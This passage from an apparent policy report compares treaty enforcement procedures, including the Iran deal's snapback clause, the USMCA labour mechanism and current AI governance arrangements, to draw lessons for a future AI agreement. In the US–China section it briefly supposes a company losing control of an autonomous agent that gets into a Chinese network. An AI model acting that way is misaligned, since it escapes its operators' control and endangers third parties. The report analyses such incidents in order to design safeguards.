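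France, Germany and Britain made a formal complaint on 14 January 2020. If they had insisted on the shortest timetable, UN sanctions could have returned by late March. Instead the participants agreed that the issues were complex and extended the deadline. Iran made its own complaint in July about how the three governments were implementing the deal, according to *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* (2020), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

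Neither complaint seems to have got far. Mallard and Sabet think both sides were using the procedure to signal displeasure without further damaging the deal, and that it may also have given them time to cool off. The written deadlines were strict, but enforcing them required a complainant willing to let the deal collapse, and in 2020 no remaining participant was.

### The failed American attempt of August 2020

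A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020, and the Trump administration wanted to keep it in place. In August it tried to use snapback without going through the Joint Commission. Its lawyers argued that the United States still counted as a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one, even though the president had ended US participation in the deal two years earlier.

The remaining participants and most of the Security Council rejected this, partly on the principle that a state can't claim benefits under an agreement it has left. The United States still declared that the sanctions were back in force and threatened to punish states that ignored them. Mallard and Sabet describe the result as "two parallel universes": the United States and a few allies considered the sanctions restored, while most other governments did not. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew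 the claim.

The automatic vote bypassed a veto over sanctions but provided no way to decide whether a notice was valid. If enough governments believed that a notice had no legal effect, they could ignore the 30-day period.

### The European notice of August 2025

Talks in 2021 and 2022 came close to bringing the United States back into the deal and Iran back into compliance. The Europeans blame Iran for rejecting two compromise texts, and Iran blames American inflexibility. Meanwhile Iran's nuclear programme grew. France, Germany and Britain cited IAEA figures in their eventual notice to the Council, which their UN envoys forwarded in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025). By late May 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 28 times the limit. It had enriched over 400 kilograms of this to 60 per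 cent, a level for which the three governments saw no credible civilian use. The IAEA can't rule out that a ninth of that amount would be enough to make a bomb.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran wasn't complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding was based on Iran's obligations under the NPT rather than the 2015 deal, and in particular on its repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and disclose undeclared material and activities. In a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Sogol Edriss Abadi says that the Director General had reported in May 2025 that Iran failed to declare nuclear material at three sites. The Director General concluded that, without credible explanations, the IAEA couldn't confirm that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

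Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities later in June. Iran then passed a law, effective 2 July, suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The three European governments said they had no part in planning or carrying out the strikes. They offered to extend Resolution 2231, and with it their right to use snapback, if Iran returned to its IAEA obligations and resumed negotiations. They decided that Iran had done neither and sent their notice on 28 August.

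The expiry date probably explains much of the timing. The Europeans had not used snapback during six years of Iranian violations, but now they were about to lose it. The 30 days had to run out before 18 October, so a notice sent after about 17 September would have been too late. China and Russia proposed extending both the deal and the resolution until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). This would have removed the October deadline but also delayed any penalty for another six months.

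On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions off. Only four of its 15 members voted in favour. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected the Chinese and Russian extension. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September. They covered Iran's financial, energy and defence sectors, among others, as *Europeans Launch UN Sanctions Process on Iran, Letter Says* (Irish, Hafezi and Nichols, 2025) had reported when the process began.

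The reversed vote still mattered, because under the usual rules Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions. But both maintain that the European notice was invalid and that the old resolutions have therefore not returned. UN sanctions work only as far as governments enforce them, and these two are among Iran's most important partners.

### What happened to inspections

On 9 September, during the 30 days, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on arrangements for resuming cooperation. The threat of snapback may have helped, since it gave Iran an obvious reason to offer something then. The return of sanctions less than three weeks later led Iran to declare the Cairo arrangement unworkable and stop carrying it out. In this case Abadi does connect the loss of cooperation to snapback.

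Iran had stopped allowing the deal's extra inspections years before, and it suspended the rest of its cooperation because of the June attacks. When the three governments, known together as the E3, gave notice, they said that the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium and was not monitoring important sites.

Snapback can't have caused the strikes on Iran in June 2025, which came two months before the notice. More strikes followed in February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned, but the timing alone doesn't show that the sanctions led to them. Iran's stockpile, the lack of inspections and its conflict with Israel would all have existed without the snapback clause.

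The old sanctions were already back when the IAEA's Board referred its finding to the Security Council in September 2026, and snapback can't add new ones. Any further measures would need an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China can veto. Britain, France or the United States can veto a resolution to lift the old sanctions again, which puts Iran in roughly the position Iraq was in during the 1990s.

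### Who may trigger snapback?

Shortly after the deal, RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal* warned that the provisions contained "potentially problematic areas of ambiguity". Ten years later, governments were arguing about whether the complainant had to complete every earlier stage, whether it had to be keeping its own promises, and whether Iran's conduct violated the deal.

The two documents differ on the first question. Paragraph 11 of the resolution says only that the Council must vote after receiving a notice, and paragraph 10 merely "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures first. But paragraph 37 of the deal says that the notice should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust those procedures. Russia argued that the deal and the resolution are inseparable, so no one could send a valid notice without completing the earlier stages. It made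 this argument in a note attached to its UN envoy's *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (Polyanskiy, 2025).

The Europeans answered that they had completed the stages. Their notice relied on paragraph 11 but also recounted their complaint of January 2020, the meetings that followed, and the talks of 2021 and 2022. The EU's coordinator had publicly acknowledged the complaint on the day they made it. Russia replied that the procedure had never properly started, because the text had no rules on how the time limits started or which days counted toward them, and because the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the procedure.

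Russia's last point is weak. Paragraph 36 lets a participant refer an issue to the Commission without the Commission's consent. If consent were required, Iran could have blocked every complaint against itself, because it is a member of the Commission, which normally acts by consensus. Russia has a better argument about the formal record, because the participants agreed to extend the 2020 deadline and it isn't obvious when, if ever, that extension ended. Even so, it's hard to see what another round of meetings would have added. The foreign ministers had discussed the dispute, an advisory board was optional, and more than five years had passed since the complaint began a process that was supposed to take 35 days.

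Russia and Iran have a stronger argument about the Europeans' own conduct. The EU and the three governments were due to lift further sanctions on 18 October 2023 and didn't. Russia cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice to argue that states that had broken their own commitments couldn't enforce Iran's. The Europeans insisted that they had "consistently upheld their commitments", which is hard to reconcile with the missed deadline. Their best defence may be paragraph 36, which Iran had also used and which lets a participant stop meeting its commitments if its complaint remains unresolved. If this justified Iran's reductions after its 2018 complaint, it could presumably also justify the Europeans keeping some sanctions after their 2020 complaint.

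The most difficult question is whether Iran's reductions could count as "significant non-performance" if paragraph 36 allowed them. Russia said they could not, because they were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. That reading would let a respondent protect itself from snapback indefinitely by complaining first, but under the opposite reading, Iran's only remedy against the United States exposed it to UN sanctions. The negotiators don't seem to have dealt with this conflict. Mallard and Sabet point out that the deal doesn't even specify whether Iran, after complaining about sanctions relief, could reduce its compliance on its own or needed permission.

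No court or other body had the authority to settle any of this, so each government decided for itself, as in 2020. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the notice violated the dispute procedure, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) condemned it the next day. The 2025 notice had far more support than the one in 2020, probably because the Europeans had never left the deal and had at least started with the Joint Commission. An AI agreement with an automatic penalty would need to say who decides whether a party has triggered it properly, preferably someone who can rule before the penalty takes effect.

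### Did the threat work?

The United States and its European allies believed that sanctions had brought Iran into negotiations, and they worried that Russia and China would block the return of sanctions. Mallard and Sabet say the negotiators designed snapback to prevent this. Without some such guarantee, the Western governments would have had to give up their main source of pressure in exchange for promises, and they might well have refused.

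Iran complied with severe limits for more than three years after the deal came into operation in January 2016. The American ambassador had told the Security Council in 2015 that Iran would lose two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. Mallard and Sabet also find it plausible that fear of snapback restrained Iran after May 2019, though they acknowledge that they can't confirm this without records of Iran's internal deliberations. Iranian officials took the threat seriously enough in 2020 to say that Iran might leave the NPT, as North Korea had done, if it were carried out.

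Other things could explain Iran's compliance equally well. It was receiving some sanctions relief, it was under close inspection, and it wanted to keep Europe, Russia and China on its side against Washington. The book chapter *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) gives much of the credit to the Joint Commission, which it presents as effective at solving practical problems. In April 2017 the Commission noted that all participants were keeping their commitments. The chapter goes too far in claiming that the Commission also helped resolve the crisis caused by the American withdrawal. The draft agreement the chapter cites as evidence was never signed, and the crisis got much worse.

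Iran's later conduct suggests the threat of snapback weakened over time. It raised enrichment from 4.5 per cent in 2019 to 60 per cent while the Europeans still had the right to restore UN sanctions. Snapback deters a state that has something to lose, and after 2018 American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran had gained from the deal.

The penalty was part of the problem, because the complainant had to choose between talking and restoring every UN sanction at once. Iran had also announced that it would stop complying altogether if the sanctions returned. Mallard and Sabet argue that this left a wide range of violations too small to justify using snapback. Iran's reductions in compliance were well suited to exploiting this gap, because each step was only slightly worse than the one before. For a future Middle Eastern treaty, Mallard and Sabet recommend a series of penalties,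 from public criticism through targeted sanctions to a trade embargo.

The main criticism of the deal is that it had no penalty for any participant except Iran. Mallard and Sabet call this its "Achilles heel". They suggest either that the negotiators never considered a serious violation by one of the other participants, or that the major powers wouldn't submit to real enforcement when they didn't have to. Carroll says the deal provided "no real consequences" for American withdrawal, while the returning sanctions were devastating for Iran.

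A penalty for the United States probably would not have changed Trump's decision. He had campaigned on leaving the deal, and the United States could have vetoed any UN sanctions against it. The dispute procedure also offered little to Iran, which suffered the first major breach. A more modest remedy might have helped Iran stay in the deal. For example, the other participants could have agreed in advance to compensate it for lost trade, or to relax specified nuclear limits in proportion to the sanctions relief it had lost. Iran could then have responded within the deal, and everyone would have known which reductions in compliance were legitimate.

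Both assessments can be right about different periods. Snapback probably helped get the deal signed, and may have helped keep Iran within its limits while the United States also kept its commitments. Once the United States left, the procedure couldn't restore the deal, and the threat against Iran wasn't enough to preserve what remained of it. The experience may also make other governments less willing to accept a similar clause, as Mallard and Sabet warned in 2021.

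### What Iran received for accepting it

The deal promised Iran a lot. The Security Council ended its nuclear sanctions on Iran, and the United States and the EU lifted or suspended many of their own. Carroll puts Iran's losses under sanctions at more than $100 billion. The remaining UN restrictions were due to expire in stages, including the arms embargo in 2020 and the missile restrictions in 2023. Iran could continue to enrich uranium at a low level. The other parties also promised to help it rebuild a research reactor and to work with it on nuclear medicine and power plants.

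The terms also made snapback politically easier to accept. Snapback was due to expire after ten years, and under the resolution, the deal set no precedent for any other state. Britain told the Council that, after full implementation, Iran would be treated like any other state without nuclear weapons. Russia later wrote that Iran, by agreeing to snapback at the end of the talks, had shown that it never intended to break its commitments. Iran may also have had little choice, because it would have remained under sanctions if the negotiations had failed.

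Iran therefore mostly received relief from penalties that the other participants had imposed, so they gave up little. This arrangement is difficult to reproduce with a major AI power. China is the closest case, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced AI chips. Washington could relax these controls in return for limits on training, and the controls would return automatically if China broke the limits.

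But chips are harder to take back than permission to trade. Iran's oil income would shrink soon after sanctions returned, whereas a Chinese data centre would keep the chips it had already bought. The penalty would work better if China received chips in small batches, or rented computing power from data centres in other countries, whose owners could cut off access. The penalty would also weaken as China's own chips improved. And after the US withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask what would happen if a later American president restored the controls without any violation.

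The United States is an even harder case, because no one currently imposes penalties on it that a deal could lift. It would have to accept the risk of new penalties, whereas Iran gained relief from existing ones. China and the United States could perhaps make the arrangement mutual if China suspended its export controls on rare-earth metals and the United States suspended its controls on chips. Each side could then restore its controls if the other cheated. But with only two parties, this would be little more than an agreed form of retaliation unless someone else decided whether a violation had happened.

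## The North American trade agreement's procedure against single factories

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, has a procedure that acts against individual workplaces, whereas the procedures described so far all acted against states. Under its Facility-Specific Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, the United States can accuse a single factory, mine or call centre in Mexico of denying its workers the right to form a union and bargain collectively. Any penalty applies to what that site sells. By August 2026 the United States had used the mechanism in about 40 cases, while Mexico had never used it against an American site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026).

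*The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) explains that the negotiators developed the mechanism to deal with one old problem, the labour rights of Mexican workers. Many Mexican employers had contracts with "protection unions", which served management and often never consulted the workers. NAFTA's side agreement on labour allowed full dispute settlement only over safety, child labour and minimum wages, so it offered little to workers who wanted a different union.

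### From petition to penalty

Only a government can start a case, but US rules let any interested party petition for one, as Wallace (2026) notes on the US Chamber of Commerce's website. Mexican unions have filed many of the petitions. *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), also describes a hotline for confidential tips. A committee of US officials has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the United States asks Mexico to review the site.

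Mexico then has ten days to say whether it will conduct a review, and 45 days from the request to finish it. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a plan for the company to correct it, called a course of remediation. If they can't agree, or if Mexico finds no violation, the United States can ask for a panel of three independent labour experts. The panel can visit the site with Mexico's consent, and its decision is final.

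These deadlines have not always been met. The table compares them with events at Camino Rojo, a gold and silver mine in Zacatecas, using dates from USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds “Severe” Denial of Rights* (2026).

| Stage | Time allowed | What happened at Camino Rojo |
|---|---|---|
| US officials review the petition | 30 days | The petition arrived on 24 June 2024 |
| Mexico reviews the site | 45 days | Mexico reported a limited violation |
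| The governments negotiate a plan | 10 days | They failed, and the United States requested a panel on 12 December 2024 |
| The panel visits the site | 30 days | The visit took place on 16 and 17 December 2025 |
| The panel decides | 30 days | The governments published the decision on 26 March 2026 |

The periods in the table add up to 145 days, plus a little time to appoint the panel. Camino Rojo took 640.

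If the panel finds a violation, the United States can charge ordinary tariffs or impose other penalties on the site's goods. It can also turn away goods from repeat offenders. Some pressure begins well before the panel rules. USTR's *United States Seeks Mexico’s Review of Alleged Denial of Workers’ Rights* (2026) reports that when the United States asked Mexico to review a balloon factory in Guadalajara in April 2026, it also suspended the final settlement of customs accounts for the factory's goods. The goods could still enter the country, but importers no longer knew what they would eventually owe on them.

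### Why the cases all concern Mexico

Some limits on which sites the mechanism covers are the same for both countries. A site must be in manufacturing, services or mining, and its output must cross the border or compete with the other country's products. Farms are exempt.

A footnote sets different conditions for claims against Mexican and American sites. Claims against a Mexican site must concern rights under the labour laws that Mexico promised to adopt in Annex 23-A, while those against an American site must concern rights under an "enforced order" of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles union disputes. The board's orders generally need a court to enforce them, so an American worker would first have to win a domestic case and the employer would then have to disobey the order, whereas a Mexican worker can petition at the start of a dispute.

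The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Advancing worker-centred trade in the 2026 CUSMA review* therefore regards the mechanism as effectively limited to Mexico. (CUSMA is the Canadian name for the agreement.) Canada and Mexico have a similar arrangement with each other, but Canada has none with the United States. In 2019 some members of Congress called the conditions on American sites "important safeguards". Although either government may complain, the mechanism is target-specific because the text itself sets different conditions for the United States and Mexico.

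Mexico accepted this as part of a much larger bargain. The agreement kept nearly all North American trade free of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review*. The governments revised it in December 2019, partly because of pressure from Congress, and American officials later said the labour mechanism had been key to the agreement's bipartisan support. Congress also set aside $180 million over four years to help Mexico enforce its new laws.

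The mechanism also supported a reform that Mexico's government wanted. In 2019, after years of domestic debate, Mexico had enacted major labour reforms to give workers secret votes on their unions and contracts. Mexico is therefore an unusual target, since a finding against a factory could help its government enforce its own law.

### How many cases, and how they ended

The United States brought two cases in 2021, four in 2022, 12 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and six by August 2025 (Opportimes, *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico*, 2025). The first nine concerned the car industry (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *U.S. seeks labor review of Mexican garment facility*). Later cases involved mines, a cargo airline, a call centre and an ammunition maker.

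Most cases ended without a panel. HR Policy Global, an employers' association, counted 30 of 38 as resolved by August 2025. About three in ten of all cases led to a formal plan agreed by the two governments. The twelfth such plan, for a meat-processing plant in Sonora, was reached in February 2026, according to USTR's *United States and Mexico Announce Course of Remediation at Alimentos Grole Facility* (2026). In many other cases, the company fixed the problem during Mexico's review.

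HR Policy Global also thought that cases were being resolved faster, but several later ones were slow. Four plans announced in February 2026 followed petitions filed six to 15 months earlier. A dispute at a Yazaki car-parts plant in León took almost ten months, from a petition in October 2025 to the settlement reported in USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026). The same plant had been through the procedure before, according to USTR's list of cases.

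Six cases went to a panel. The United States lost the first, over the San Martín mine. In August 2025 it won the next decision, over an Atento call centre in Hidalgo. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) describes that win as the first successful labour case under any trade agreement's dispute procedure. The United States won its second case over Camino Rojo.

### The settlement at General Motors

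General Motors builds pickup trucks at Silao in central Mexico. In April 2021 workers there held a vote, required by the 2019 reform, on whether to keep their union's existing contract. Mexican labour officials stopped the vote after finding irregularities, including destroyed ballots. The United States requested a review on 12 May, and this became the first case concluded under the mechanism, according to WITA (2023), a Washington trade association.

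Mexico agreed there had been a violation. In July the two governments announced a plan for a new vote by 20 August, with government inspectors in the plant and outside observers. The workers rejected the old contract in August, and in February 2022 they elected an independent union, which soon negotiated a pay rise.

The case was well suited to a quick settlement. Mexico had stopped the first vote itself, so the United States was asking it to finish something it had started. The remedy was also easy to specify and check. And General Motors had a lot to lose, because pickup trucks that don't qualify for the agreement's terms face a 25 per cent American tariff.

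### The strike at San Martín

Los Mineros, the miners' union at Grupo México's San Martín mine in Zacatecas, went on strike in July 2007, 13 years before USMCA took effect. In June 2023 the United States asked Mexico to review the mine, alleging that the company had resumed work despite the strike and bargained with a rival group of workers. Mexico replied that the conflict predated the agreement and belonged in Mexican courts, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Mexico will address labor violations at auto facility*.

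The panel accepted that the mine was the kind of site the mechanism covers, but decided in April 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over the alleged violation. According to the Mexican government's statement in BNamericas' *USMCA labor panel resolves in favor of Mexico* (2024), the panel reasoned that a claim against Mexico could concern only events that took place after the agreement came into force and fell under the 2019 reform. This reasoning follows the footnote, which ties such claims to the laws required by Annex 23-A.

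The panel therefore never decided whether the company had violated the miners' rights. The United Steelworkers complained in *USW Disappointed in USMCA Panel Decision on San Martín Mine* (2024) that the strike remained unresolved. The decision does show that the panels have some independence from the US government, since the first one ruled against it by reading the text in a way that protected Mexico.

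An AI agreement would face the same problem with models that companies had trained before it took effect. If a company keeps running or improving an old model, its rivals may call this a new breach, while its government may call it lawful use of an existing model. The negotiators would need to decide in advance whether such use counts as a breach.

### Benefits and objections

HR Policy Global reports that the procedure affected 42,000 workers from 2021 to 2024 and recovered more than $6 million in wages, or roughly $140 per worker. Most of these workers must have gained something other than back pay, such as a fair vote or a new contract. A few gained much more, as in one early case described by USTR (2024), in which a company paid over $600,000 to at least 154 dismissed workers.

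Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers says in the American Economic Liberties Project's *First comprehensive review of USMCA labor cases shows tool delivered wins* that the mechanism hasn't significantly changed conditions for the Mexican working class, though it has helped in some places and probably set an example elsewhere. Forty cases are few for an industrial workforce as large as Mexico's. But Davis is judging the mechanism against a much bigger goal than enforcing the rules at particular sites, where it has had clear successes.

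Mexico's sovereignty objection is partly about who interprets its law. At San Martín it wanted its own courts to decide. It also objected to the Camino Rojo ruling (BNamericas, *Mexico pushes back on USMCA Camino Rojo ruling*, 2026), in which the panel found the company to be the "main promoter" of a violation that included threats against workers. The objection has some force, but the panels apply Mexican law rather than American law, and Mexico agreed to them.

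The complaint that the mechanism is one-sided is harder to answer. Rogelio Garza, head of the Mexican car industry's association, wants Mexico to be able to bring cases in the United States and Canada, according to Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR*. His association accepts that the mechanism promotes compliance but says car makers have been its main target.

The same article reports a Mexican consulting firm's view that Washington now uses the mechanism as industrial policy. American officials do little to dispel this suspicion, since they regularly say they are protecting American workers from unfair competition. But Mexican unions bring many of the petitions, and the car industry would probably account for many cases anyway, because it is a large exporter with many union members. Still, the United States chooses which petitions to pursue, and nobody checks whether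 it ignores others like them.

### The 2026 review

The three governments were due to decide in July 2026 whether to extend the agreement for another 16 years. Mexico and Canada wanted to, but the United States refused to renew it in its current form. The agreement remains in force until 2036 with annual reviews, and its dispute procedures are unchanged, according to National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*.

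Like Garza, Canadian and Mexican unions want the mechanism to apply fully to the United States and Canada. In Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026), they also ask that it cover agriculture, child and forced labour, discrimination and workplace safety, and they complain about delays and flawed investigations. The US Trade Representative has talked about better enforcement by Mexico. According to a July tracker by ICPA, a trade-compliance association, the governments had not adopted any amendment to the mechanism.

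Mexico's support for renewal suggests that access to the American market still outweighs its objections. But that access has become less secure. In June 2026 the United States used its own trade law, rather than the agreement's dispute procedure, to impose a 10 per cent tariff after deciding that Mexico and Canada had failed to enforce bans on importing goods made with forced labour. Both countries contest the tariff. A country has less reason to tolerate a one-sided procedure in return for market access if its accuser can restrict that access by other means.

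### What an AI agreement could copy

The procedure's most useful feature is probably its small penalty. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Europeans waited years to restore sanctions on Iran, but the United States has brought about 40 cases against Mexican workplaces. The United States also had far more power than Mexico, which may explain some of the difference. Still, accusing one company is less dramatic than accusing a government, and it doesn't put the whole agreement at risk.

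In an AI agreement, a limited penalty could stop a data centre from receiving new chips or selling computing power abroad until its operator fixed the problem. Giving operators a chance to fix the problem before penalizing them would suit late declarations, missing records and poor security. Petitions could also help, because an engineer may know about a secret training run long before a foreign government does.

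The timetable would need to change, because Mexico's 45-day review would outlast the 29-day training run described earlier. An AI agreement could instead copy the suspension of customs accounts, which takes effect at the request stage, and pause chip deliveries or the disputed run as soon as a credible complaint arrived. To discourage false complaints, the agreement might need to compensate companies that turned out to be innocent.

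A penalty on one site would be easier to evade in AI than in manufacturing. Customs officers can identify trucks from Silao, but a developer can copy a model and serve the same customers from another data centre. The data centre may also belong to a cloud company that knew nothing about the violation. The penalty would therefore often have to apply to the developer or the model, as with the EU's fines on AI providers or proposals to withdraw a developer's chip licence.

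The mechanism would work worst against a military facility or a company with state backing. USTR's list includes an ammunition maker, but investigators could look into its treatment of unions without learning military secrets. A military data centre has no exports to penalise, and its government would probably refuse to let a panel in. If that government had ordered the training run, asking it to conduct the first review would only give it time to hide the evidence. A government could also reimburse a favoured company for any penalty, and it would have much more reason to protect that company than Mexico had to protect General Motors from a fair union vote.

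Even against private developers, the strength of the threat depends on how much they need the complaining country's market. The United States could put pressure on foreign companies that want American customers or chips. China would have much less influence over American developers that sell little there, so identical rules could still favour the United States.

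## AI agreements and laws now in place

In late November 2026, no binding treaty devoted to AI was in force, and no international arrangement on AI let one state accuse another and get a ruling. The procedures with real penalties are domestic and apply to companies. The European Union can fine the developer of a model offered in Europe, and the United States can cut a foreign company off from American chips.

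### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't limit the size of the models anyone may train.

Under Article 29 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), parties that disagree about what the convention means or how it applies must seek a settlement through "negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". They can use the Conference of the Parties, where every party has a seat and whose tasks include helping with the "friendly settlement" of disputes. The Conference can also recommend how to interpret the convention, but it has no power to find a party in breach.

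This procedure is symmetric and very weak. It has no deadlines, inspections or compulsory court, so if the two sides can't agree, the respondent carries on as before. A complainant can't make the Conference meet on its own, because the Secretary General has to convene it only when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. By contrast, either side could request an extra session of the US–Soviet commission of the 1970s.

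The convention's only penalty is to restrict a state's part in the work of the Conference, and it has little to do with AI. The Conference may impose it on a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating its human rights principles, as it expelled Russia in 2022. The Conference can take similar measures against a party that is not a Council member.

Most of the accusations discussed so far would also fall outside the convention. It excludes national defence altogether, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government accused of a secret training run could probably rely on one of these exceptions.

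Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU applies the principles through its own AI law. Two parties could therefore owe different duties over the same conduct by their companies, so a complainant would first have to check what the respondent had declared.

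In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the convention and one ratification, by the EU in May (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada had signed, but China had not. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member states. The convention would then take effect after at least three months, so even if all four had arrived by the end of October, it could not have done so before February 2027.

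The United States looks unlikely to ratify for now. In November 2026 President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without the United States, Article 29 would mainly cover disputes between the EU and its neighbours, because EU members will apply EU rules among themselves.

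### A US–China channel for warnings

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical and do not define an incident. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and said the exchange would take place in November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so both sides probably mean the same technology.

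The governments have since added only a few details. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

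Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The US had not yet released its account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

As described so far, the channel is for exchanging information. Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. This is almost the reverse of a complaint, because the government whose company caused the problem is the one that reports it. The injured government could presumably use the same channel to accuse the other, but neither government has announced a duty to reply, a deadline or a way to examine evidence. More basically, the two countries haven't agreed to limit AI, so the accused government couldn't have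 broken any such agreement.

The channel could still be useful after an accident. If an American company lost control of an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) and the agent got into a Chinese network, an early warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks this kind of unauthorised access is a likely reason for an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

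A warning is much less credible if the attack was deliberate, because a government that ordered an attack has a strong reason to call it an accident. The US–Soviet commissions could at least compare each side's explanation with a written rule and satellite images.

To become a consultative commission, the channel would need scheduled meetings, a right to ask questions, and an agreed rule to ask about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the relationship can support much more at present, although he thinks talking could build some confidence. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, as the American commissioners of the 1970s also found.

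### UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that in October 2026 seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a new protocol.

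At a conference that ended on 21 November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on the weaker "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). In October, 163 states had supported a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The CCW works by consensus, so the majority couldn't outvote them as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention outvoted Russia in 2018.

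Autonomous weapons have no dispute procedure yet, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) offers a modest model. Under its amended protocol on mines, parties consult each other about problems, directly or through the UN Secretary-General, but they have no right to a challenge inspection. At the November conference, the parties couldn't review how they were carrying out the convention because they disagreed about procedure.

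Evidence would be a serious problem for a tougher procedure. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. An inspector could examine a captured drone and still not know whether a person had approved the strike. The parties would need to agree in advance to keep records of each attack, and armies would be very reluctant to show these to an opponent.

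The main American initiative on other military uses of AI is a 2023 political declaration on responsible use. It is not legally binding and has no complaint procedure.

### How the European Commission can act against a developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a much more complete procedure, but the accused is a company. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind most chatbots. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the example of states A and B. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will.

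The Commission can start by asking a provider for documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including the source code. The Commission can act on its own initiative, but companies that build products on a model can also complain about the provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk.

If there is a problem, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These commitments resemble the plans that the United States and Mexico agree on for individual factories.

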